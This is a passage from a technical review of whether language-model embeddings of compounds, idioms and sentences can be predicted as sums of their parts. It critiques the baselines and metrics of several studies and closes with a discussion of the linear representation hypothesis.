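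A prediction counted as correct only if no other compound was closer to it than the right one. When the rarest tenth of the compounds were held out, CAM was correct for 45% of the compounds it had learned from and 12% of the new ones, while the regression was correct for 19% and 9%. With random held-out sets, CAM was correct for 17% of the new compounds and the regression for 16%. These figures are far above chance, but in most cases some other compound was closer to the prediction than the right one. A mean cosine of 0.85 for transformer embeddings does not rule out the same outcome, because "bookshop" may be as close to "book" plus "store" as "bookstore" is.

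### Static vectors and caption models

Nagar and colleagues tested FastText, a static embedding model with no attention or masked training, on the adjective–noun phrases. Its separation was 0.555, about the same as BERT's 0.542, so a low score on this test is not by itself evidence that attention or masked training is the cause.

The FastText result is odd, however. Researchers usually embed a phrase with static vectors by averaging the vectors of its words, so the sum of those vectors points in almost exactly the same direction as the phrase. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) found a cosine of 0.99 for word2vec, as expected from averaging. Nagar and colleagues do not explain how they embedded phrases with FastText. They may have entered "red ball" as a single string, which FastText can embed from its sequences of characters. In that case, the score reflects this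 procedure more than the word vectors.

Zaazou and Thomas took 5,000 pairs of an object and a background, such as "bird" and "swamp", and compared the embedding of each pair with the sum of the embeddings of its two words. They mainly studied CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are trained contrastively on images and text. For these models, they put the words into captions such as "a photo of a bird, swamp". They concluded that the models' text encoders are highly additive and that BERT is much less so.

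Their cosines also need a baseline, and we can calculate a rough one from ρ, the cosine between the two words. If the pair embedding had no special relation to its words, the earlier formula for unrelated sums, 2ρ/√(2 + 2ρ), would apply. If it were identical to one word's embedding, the cosine would be √((1 + ρ)/2). The last two columns apply these formulas to the average similarities that Zaazou and Thomas report.

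| Model | Cosine between the words | Cosine between sum and pair | Expected if unrelated | Expected if one word is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

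All the models score above the level for unrelated items, but only word2vec clearly scores higher than it would if the pair's embedding merely copied that of one word. The cosines for CLIP and SigLIP 2 are therefore consistent with additive composition but don't show that both words contribute. Testing that would require measuring the similarity between the pair and each word separately. The table also weakens the contrast with BERT, because the larger SigLIP 2 model scores 0.06 higher than BERT but exceeds its own baseline by slightly less than BERT does.

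### Do the invented compounds rule out training as the cause?

Nagar and colleagues found that sums of word embeddings predict the embeddings of invented compounds about as well as those of existing ones. With Mistral's embeddings, the plain sum scores 0.854 on the existing compounds in LADEC and 0.862 on the invented ones, and ridge regression scores 0.914 and 0.925. They conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training.

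The comparison does show that if "zoodough" was absent from a model's training data, the match with "zoo" plus "dough" must come from some general way of handling combinations, because the model cannot have learned an embedding for that particular word. But training could have produced that general ability, since the network computes the embedding of "zoodough" with weights learned from many other compounds and phrases.

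Slightly higher scores for invented compounds are also unsurprising. "Hotdog" has a conventional meaning that can move its embedding away from those of "hot" and "dog", whereas "zoodough" has no established meaning beyond that of its parts. A tokeniser is also more likely to split an unfamiliar string into pieces that resemble those parts.

To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, an experimenter would need an untrained control with the same network, tokeniser and pooling rule but random weights. In both the trained and untrained networks, the experimenter would compare each sum of word embeddings with the embeddings of the right compound and of wrong ones. If the untrained network did as well as the trained one, the architecture, the tokeniser or the pooling rule would be enough to explain the result. If additivity appeared only after training, architecture alone could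 not explain it. The experimenter would need to try several sets of random weights, because any one set might be unusual. Untrained BERT already does well on one measure of sentence structure, so this control matters in practice. Outsiders can run it on open models, but not on commercial models that they reach only through an interface.

Nagar and colleagues' account of BERT also conflicts with their conclusion. They suggest that masked training may make embeddings less additive. If training can reduce additivity, it can presumably increase it too, so architecture is only part of the explanation.

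### Earlier tests found the words but little of the phrase

The evidence in 2020 looked much less favourable to composition. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested BERT and four related models on 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity. It checked whether the cosines between the phrase embeddings followed the ratings. The correlations were strong, especially for phrase embeddings made by averaging token vectors.

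But phrases with similar meanings often share words, so a model could do well by detecting the overlap. Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same words in opposite orders. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity of 0.81, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.38. On these pairs, many correlations dropped to about zero. Placing the phrases in sentences helped a little, but the best correlation was still below 0.3.

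Yu and Ettinger found the same pattern with paraphrases. A small neural network could distinguish paraphrases from unrelated phrases very accurately until they made the phrases in every pair share exactly half their words. The network then had to classify "communication infrastructure", for example, as a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure". The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

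These results are compatible with those of Nagar and colleagues, because additive embeddings would also fail the reversed-phrase test. A plain sum ignores word order, so it predicts a similarity of 1 for every reversed pair, whatever the ratings. If the two words are weighted unequally, the predicted similarity depends only on how similar they are to each other. Yu and Ettinger's finding that the embeddings carry little beyond word content is therefore roughly what a sum would produce. Their results do not establish additivity, since other kinds of embedding could fail in the same way, but they do show that an additive embedding misses meaning that comes from how the words combine.

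The models did well on one test that was meant to require composition. In this test, "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". Adding the word embeddings might give the right result without distinguishing the senses of "ran", because "horse" is related to "gallop". Yu and Ettinger suspect that such word associations influenced the result. The test also has only 16 combinations of phrase and comparison word.

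### Longer phrases and the weight of the right-hand part

Two years later, Liu and Neubig moved from two-word phrases to 823,000 phrases of many lengths. They fitted their formulas on 90% of the phrases and tested them on held-out phrases. The affine map usually scored best by raw cosine. For BERT's [CLS] token, the fitted weights were 12 for the left part of the phrase and 20 for the right part.

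Addition looks less accurate when measured by the error ratio, which is the distance to the true phrase divided by the distance to a random one, so lower is better. "First token" means [CLS] or its equivalent, and DeBERTa is another model related to BERT.

| Embedding | Left part alone | Right part alone | Plain sum | Affine map | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first token | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
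| RoBERTa, first token | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa, first token | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| BERT, mean | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, mean | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, mean | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, mean | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The table omits the ratios for GPT-2's last token because the published values match those for BERT's [CLS] token to four decimal places, probably through a printing error.

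In every row, copying the right-hand part beats the plain sum. The affine map improves on the copy only for mean-pooled embeddings, by 0.01 to 0.08. Much of the map's success therefore comes from the right-hand part, which is often most of the phrase. Mean pooling strengthens this effect because the phrase and its longer part share most of their tokens. This probably also explains why mean-pooled embeddings of longer phrases were easier to predict (length and similarity correlated at 0.71 to 0.79).

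Cosine similarity is clearly misleading for DeBERTa's first token. The affine map's predictions have a cosine of 0.9997 with the true phrase embeddings, the highest in the study, but their error ratio is 0.94. They are hardly closer to the right phrase than to a random one, as if the map had learned little more than the average embedding.

### Idioms and opaque compounds

For some phrases, a good embedding should differ from the sum of the word embeddings. A ladybird, for example, is a beetle, not a bird. If the sum fits "ladybird" as well as it fits "bookstore", then either the model has placed "ladybird" too close to birds, or the measure is too coarse to detect the difference. A convincing test of composition should find small errors for transparent phrases like "bookstore" and larger errors for opaque ones like "ladybird". Researchers usually check this by correlating the similarity between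 predicted and real embeddings with human ratings of how well the words explain the phrase's meaning.

LADEC includes such ratings. For idioms, Liu and Neubig built CHIP, a dataset of 1,001 expressions. They matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Matching frequency matters because in earlier datasets the more frequent phrases also tended to be more compositional, so a model sensitive only to frequency could appear to match human ratings. Three annotators rated each expression from 1 to 3.

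The correlations with human ratings are as follows. Nagar and colleagues' figures use LADEC's ratings of how predictable the meaning of the compound is.

| Embedding | LADEC compounds | CHIP idioms and matched phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.28 | |
| OpenAI Large | 0.23 | |
| Mistral | 0.22 | |
| BERT, first token | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| BERT, mean | | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, first token | | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa, mean | | 0.14 |
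| DeBERTa, first token | | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, mean | | −0.04 |
| GPT-2, last token | | 0.01 |
| GPT-2, mean | | −0.05 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because LADEC consists of single words while CHIP contains longer expressions, and the studies used different correlation coefficients (Pearson for LADEC and Spearman for CHIP). But the agreement is weak in both. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ratings. The commercial models do treat transparent and opaque compounds somewhat differently, as Nagar and colleagues argue, but their embeddings do not account for most of the difference that people perceive.

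The second part of a compound matters more than the first. For the commercial models, the similarity scores correlate at 0.29 to 0.44 with ratings of how well the second part keeps its meaning, but at only 0.09 to 0.16 with the same ratings for the first part. In English the second part is usually the head, the word that names the kind of thing, so the score drops more when the second part loses its meaning, as in "ladybird" (which is not a bird), than when the first part does.

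Liu and Neubig also asked annotators which part of each expression contributed more to its meaning. Similarities computed from the models' embeddings matched the annotators' choices in 44% to 53% of cases, no better than guessing. For example, annotators considered "noble gas" closer to "gas", while RoBERTa's embedding was closer to "noble". Another test measured how often the embeddings could be used to tell an idiom from its matched phrase, assuming that the idiom should be harder to predict. The best embedding was right 60% of the time.

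Part of the disagreement may come from missing context. The instructions told annotators to judge the idiomatic meaning when an expression also had a literal one, but the models received the expression without a sentence around it. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that supplies the context. It compares a sentence containing an idiom with a figurative paraphrase, masks one word of the idiom at a time, and records the change in similarity:

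Δⱼ = |S(full) − S(word j masked)|

A large change suggests that the word contributes to the figurative meaning. This could distinguish idioms like "spill the beans", where "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets, from idioms like "kick the bucket", whose words have no such roles. A sum could represent the first kind only if the vector for "beans" reflected the meaning "secrets", and the embedding of the word by itself is unlikely to reflect it.

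How language models process idioms is another reason to expect sums to fail. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced the parts of the models that process idioms and found attention heads that are active across many different ones. It also found that earlier processing increased the attention between an idiom's words. Each word's contribution then depends on which other words are present, and a sum with fixed weights cannot reproduce this.

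Miletić and Schulte im Walde noted in *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures* (2023) that static embeddings still outperformed transformers at predicting how compositional a noun compound is. Their 2024 survey, *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, concluded that transformers capture the meaning of multiword expressions inconsistently and rely on surface patterns and memorised information.

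More recent work on generative models tests separately what the embeddings contain and what the models can do with it. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 12 models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. One task required the models to recognise, for example, that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models were often worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 67%, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored 46%. Yet similarities between the models' internal vectors distinguished the two kinds of compound better than chance throughout.

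Dhar and colleagues found a similar gap on inferences such as whether an alleged thief is a thief. Linear classifiers could read the answer from the hidden states with better-than-chance accuracy, while the models' own answers varied widely between versions. The classifiers' accuracy shows that some of the information is linearly separable, but this can be true even if a phrase's embedding is not the sum of its words' embeddings. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers' accuracy also does not show that the models use this information when they answer.

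## Can a sentence embedding be split into a sum of its attributes?

Sentence attributes such as "mentions a location", unlike the words in a phrase, have no embeddings of their own, so Guo and colleagues estimate a vector for each attribute from their 2,458 dialogue requests. For example, the request "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" mentions a genre, a theatre name and a location. Each request is labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, and the labels occur in 90 different combinations. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier form of the method to split the embeddings of simple sentences into vectors for subject, verb and object.

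### Solving for the concept vectors

The first step is to average the embeddings of all requests with the same combination of concepts, about 27 requests per combination. The averages form a matrix U with 90 rows. A second matrix, A, also has 90 rows, and 47 columns for the concepts. It has a 1 where a combination includes a concept and a 0 where it does not. If the embeddings are sums of concept vectors, then

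AX = U

where the 47 rows of X are the unknown concept vectors.

To test combination i, Guo and colleagues delete row i from both matrices and solve for X with the pseudo-inverse, which minimises the total squared error. They then add up the vectors of the concepts in the missing combination:

ûᵢ = aᵢX

Here aᵢ is the deleted row of A. They compare ûᵢ with the true average uᵢ and repeat the procedure for all 90 combinations. For the permuted baseline, they shuffle the rows of A first.

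In the grid of two colours and two objects, the method leaves out "blue cube" and predicts it from the other three points as red cube + blue ball − red ball, or (2, 3) + (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (5, 4), which is correct for the original parallelogram. If "blue cube" were really at (9, 5), the prediction would be the same, and its cosine with the actual point would still be 0.986.

The prediction is more meaningful than the individual concept vectors. In the grid, we can change the concept vectors by adding any vector to both colours and subtracting it from both objects, and every sum stays the same. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate their contributions. If a concept occurs in only one combination, deleting that combination removes all information about the concept, so the pseudo-inverse sets its vector to zero.

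### Why the highest cosine comes with the smallest gain

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a small SBERT model, an OpenAI embedding model and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For Hits@5, the candidates are the 90 averages.

| Model | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Gain | Hits@5, real labels | Hits@5, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
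| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Llama has the highest cosine because its embeddings share a large common component, which the method can reproduce without any useful labels. Every row of A contains three or four ones, even after shuffling, so the solution can include between a quarter and a third of the common component in each concept vector. Any three or four of these vectors then add up to roughly all of it. This leaves room for the real labels to raise the cosine by only 0.18 for Llama, compared with 0.51 for SBERT.

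Llama's normalised score is still the highest, but its Hits@5 is the lowest, so the ranking depends on the measure. The Hits@5 differences are also small, since 0.59 and 0.52 are about six combinations apart. These figures are good evidence that all three models have some additive structure, but they only weakly indicate which has the most.

The shuffled baseline may also be too easy to beat. Theatre names and film genres occur in requests about films, so the labels reveal the topic. If ten of the 90 combinations concerned films, a prediction that captured only the topic would put the right combination among the five nearest about half the time. Shuffling labels across all topics destroys this information, so the gain over the baseline includes the gain from topic alone. Shuffling labels only within each topic would be a stricter control.

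### Does additivity grow during training?

Guo and colleagues also tracked BERT's [CLS] vector through two million training steps. They used checkpoints from the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different random starting weights. In the table, "relative gain" is the gain over the shuffled-label score, as a percentage of that score. "Share of room" is the normalised score introduced earlier.

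| Training steps | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Relative gain | Share of room | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 13.8% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 13.6% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 10.5% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 4.3% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 4.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

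They conclude that compositionality increases steadily with training, citing the raw cosine and the squared error. After 20,000 steps the raw cosine rises, but the cosine with shuffled labels rises faster. The relative gain falls by almost two thirds, and the share of room stays at about half. The squared error drops from 65 to 21 over the same period, but it would also drop if the embeddings became shorter. The table therefore shows a jump in compositionality in the first 20,000 steps and no clear growth afterwards.

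Even the jump is in doubt, because Hits@5 is 0.44 both before training and after a million steps, with a high of 0.55 in between.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the early peak in the relative gain. It tracked five BERT models with different random starting weights over two million training steps. In the first 100,000 steps, the models' vectors quickly separated by token. After that, this separation weakened while structure related to pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens grew. A sum should work best when each word contributes the same vector whatever its neighbours are, so growing sensitivity to context could reduce additivity. But the paper measured token vectors rather than [CLS], and the steady share of room gives little sign that additivity declined.

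### What random weights preserve

BERT's architecture suggests why even a random network combines the vectors of its input words almost additively. The [CLS] token starts with the same vector in every sentence, and the residual stream carries this vector through all the layers. Small random weights keep the attention scores close to zero, so attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens and adds something close to an average of their transformed vectors. The resulting embedding has a large component that all sentences share, which keeps the cosine similarity between any two sentences high, and a small, nearly additive summary of the sentence's words.

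Other studies support parts of this explanation:

- *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) found that the token vectors within a sequence become almost parallel as they pass through an untrained BERT, unless the residual connections are strong enough.
- Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different inputs to an autoregressive transformer have different last-token vectors with probability 1, even when the weights are random. The proof does not cover BERT's [CLS] vector, and vectors can differ without being far apart or additive.
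- *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) links the loss of information about token identity to the training objective. An untrained network has no objective that favours discarding it.

Random networks can also produce good results for a different kind of additive decomposition. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the directions from trained and random networks received similar automatic interpretability scores. But each direction in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while directions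 in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Together with BERT's Hits@5, this suggests that training mainly changes what the parts of a sum represent, and that a test whose labels closely track particular words may not detect the change. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) had already proposed a baseline for trained sentence encoders, built from pretrained word vectors and random, untrained layers.

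### Does the last layer lose additivity?

Comparing layers raises a similar problem. The SBERT model has six layers, and layer 0 is the set of starting vectors before any attention.

| Layer | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Gain | Share of room | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
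| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Guo and colleagues report an abrupt loss of compositionality at the last layer, which they attribute to specialisation for the training task. The raw cosine falls sharply there, but the shuffled cosine falls twice as far, so the gain is larger than at any other layer. Most of the drop therefore reflects embeddings that are more spread out overall. Contrastive training would have this effect, because it pushes the final embeddings of unrelated sentences apart. Still, the share of room and Hits@5 suggest a modest loss of additivity after layers 4 and 5.

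Layer 0 matters more for interpreting the table. No token has yet received information from any other, so mean pooling makes the sentence embedding roughly an average of fixed word vectors. Yet Hits@5 is 0.59, the same as at the last layer. Much of the score could therefore come from words shared by requests with the same labels. The middle layers improve on the layer 0 score by at most 0.07, or about six combinations.

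### Adding and subtracting whole sentences

A harder test is to add or subtract the embeddings of two sentences and see whether the result represents a sensible third one. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, trained a system called InterSent to do this. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, an operator combines two vectors, and a decoder writes out the result as text. They compared plain addition and subtraction with small neural networks as operators, training the system with each. ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a reference sentence, gave these scores out of 100:

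| Operator | Fusing two sentences | Removing one sentence from another |
|---|---|---|
| Addition or subtraction | 59.0 | 62.3 |
| Small neural network | 82.2 | 64.3 |

Subtraction was almost as good as the neural network, but addition was much worse. One reason may be that addition ignores order, while the parts of a fused sentence must be connected in a particular order. For example, one fusion begins "Wanting to do more than just straight news" and continues with the hiring of comedians.

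In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing encoders support set-like operations, such as difference, without being trained to do so. They used GPT-3.5 to fuse neighbouring sentences from news articles. For example, if sentence A fuses B and D, subtracting B's embedding from A's should give a vector closer to D's embedding than to B's. Averaged over several thresholds for how much closer it had to be, this held in 76% of cases for a small SBERT model, 59% for Llama 2, 56% for an OpenAI GPT-3 embedding model and 43% for RoBERTa.

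This criterion is easy to satisfy when the required margin is small. For embeddings of length 1,

(A − B) · B = A · B − 1

which is never positive. Subtracting B therefore moves the result away from B whether or not it moves it towards D. Crowded embeddings may also do worse for a reason unrelated to composition. The shared component cancels in A − B but still makes up most of D, so the cosine between them is small. Unless the margins allow for this, they penalise crowded models. Checking whether D is the nearest of many candidate sentences would be more convincing.

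Bansal and colleagues also projected the embeddings of overlaps and unions onto the plane through A and B. Both usually fell between A and B. The direction of A + B also lies between them, so this position does not show whether a vector represents what the two sentences share or everything that either contains.

Subtraction can even create similarity between two embeddings. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the DeepSeek-V3 vectors of a sentence and its English paraphrase, which made the two much more similar. The paper explains that where the sentence vectors had almost no component along the translation vector, subtracting it added the same component to both. For example, if x, p and t are orthogonal unit vectors, x and p have a cosine of 0, while x − t and p − t have a cosine of 0.5. Removing only each vector's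 existing component along t avoids this problem.

### Sums that keep track of position

A sum can represent word order if each part encodes a word together with its position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested such sums on seven open language models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. They studied the vector at the full stop, where an autoregressive model first has access to the whole sentence, and approximated it as

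W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a learned vector for a word, rᵢ is a learned vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other. W is a matrix and b a constant vector. For any fixed role, the formula multiplies the word's vector by one matrix, so "The spy helped the poet" becomes

M(subject)f(spy) + M(verb)f(helped) + M(object)f(poet) + b

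This is a linear factorisation with subject, verb and object as the attributes, and it has the same general additive form as Mitchell and Lapata's Au + Bv. "The poet helped the spy" now gets a different vector because the matrices for subject and object differ.

To test the approximation, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the models' real vectors, then gave it the sums instead. For simple subject–verb–object sentences, the decoder recovered every word in the right order. For lists of nouns, it did about as well with sums that encoded position as with the real vectors, but poorly with sums that ignored position.

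The approximation also worked for some combinations of word and role that McCoy and colleagues had left out when fitting it, such as a noun that had never appeared as the subject. An ordinary factorisation could not predict such combinations, because it would have no vector for that noun as subject. The role matrices supply one from what the fit learned about the noun in other positions. Accuracy on the new pairings was well above what the decoder could get by placing the unfamiliar words at random.

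McCoy and colleagues also edited the real vectors by subtracting the part for one noun in its role and adding the part for another. The decoder then usually produced the edited sentence. In GPT-OSS, they made similar edits across many tokens and layers and checked the model's own answers on arithmetic, logic, code and language tasks. Across 31 kinds of edit, the answers changed as intended 90% of the time on average. These results are stronger evidence than a high cosine because they show that the additive parts influence what the model does.

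### What the sum leaves out

For SBERT's final layer, a cosine of 0.776 means that even a perfectly scaled prediction would miss about 40% of the average embedding's squared length. Guo and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including non-linear interactions between concepts, missing concepts and inaccurate labels. For example, a theatre's name can indicate a location that is missing from the labels.

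The labels are also coarse. They record that a request mentions a location, but not which one. An embedding could be an exact sum of vectors for "Newark", "Adventure" and "AMC NewPark" and still leave a large residual in this test. Averaging about 27 requests removes some of that detail, so the residuals for individual requests are probably larger. The residuals alone therefore cannot show how much of a sentence's meaning is non-additive.

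McCoy and colleagues' residuals are easier to interpret because their labels include every word that varies. With more complex sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the sums. They infer that the real vectors contain an imperfect version of the additive structure, and that the sums remove the imperfections. Part of the improvement may also come from computing each sum from the correct words and positions. The residuals mostly hindered this decoder, but its only task was to recover the words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the residuals may help language models with less rigid aspects of meaning.

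## Where do vector sums and offsets work inside language models, and where do they fail?

McCoy and colleagues changed what a model's vectors encoded by subtracting the part for one noun and adding the part for another. Much research on reading and controlling language models relies on a simpler version of this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a high-level concept, such as gender or the language of a text, corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

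### The hypothesis in symbols

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis for the last layer of an autoregressive model. In the next-token formula introduced earlier, they write λ(x) for emb(x), the vector of the text so far, and γ(y) for unemb(y), the output vector of a possible next token y.

A concept, in their sense, is something about the output that can change by itself, such as male to female. Pairs of words that differ only in this respect, such as "king" and "queen", define it. The concept has a direction g if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of g:

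γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg, with α > 0

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so this condition is weaker than a constant offset. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction but have different lengths, so the four words do not form a parallelogram.

The direction g also works as a probe. Dividing one softmax probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = αλ(x) · g

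so the log odds of "queen" over "king" are a linear function of the text vector. To control the output, we need a vector l to add to λ(x). It should satisfy l · g > 0, which raises the odds of "queen", and l · g′ = 0 for the direction g′ of any concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding l then leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, because capitalisation and gender vary independently.

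The model's probabilities do not determine the angles between concept directions. If we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A, every probability stays the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes independently varying concepts orthogonal. They call this a causal inner product and estimate it as

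⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. Using it is equivalent to whitening the space. It also turns a direction for reading a concept into one for controlling it, through l = Cov(γ)⁻¹g.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each of a concept's word pairs, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the left-out pair aligned with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned much better than random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. When they added growing multiples of the gender vector to the vector for the text "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

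### How much do the angles show?

Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extended the method from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal". It also found orthogonality between general and specific categories.

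Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this geometry appears almost everywhere. They reproduced it with invented categories of unrelated objects, and with random, untrained token vectors. Joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although opposites should point in opposite directions. They explain that whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles, and that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions.

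This is a strong objection to treating orthogonality as evidence of learned structure. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that word pairs share a direction, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random pairs under the same inner product.

### One hypothesis or several?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which transformations of a vector space they treat as only redescribing it. This matters because offsets and probes, although both are lists of d numbers, change in different ways when the coordinates change.

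In the original grid of colours and objects, the colour offset is (3, 1) and the probe 2x − y has coefficients (2, −1). If we double every x coordinate, the offset becomes (6, 1), and the probe must become (1, −1) to give the same readings. The step from red to blue still raises the reading by 5, but the cosine between the offset and the probe drops from 0.71 to 0.58.

Every invertible linear transformation, including whitening, preserves constant offsets, factorisation and flat boundaries. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, and uniform scaling changes lengths. Whether two concept directions are similar therefore depends on the choice of geometry, but whether a concept is linearly separable does not. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. But they say that anyone who draws a more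 general conclusion should check that the angles are stable across training runs.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

Lee and colleagues point out that one counterexample would refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions. The weak version, that models represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify a model, a layer, a feature, a dataset and an acceptable error, as well as whether the model uses the information or it is merely available in the vectors.

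Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes identified black and white stones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were the current player's stones and the opponent's. Because the players alternate, a stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and which colour is to move. This is the same kind of combination that no flat boundary could separate in the grid.

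Park and colleagues' theorems cover only the last layer. However, experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues note, and the reason is unknown.

Concepts can also be composed from directions without adding vectors. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), each attribute corresponds to a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. "Bird" could be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and "eagle" a smaller region inside it where "can hunt" also holds. This account requires attributes to be linearly separable.

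### Analogies on hidden states

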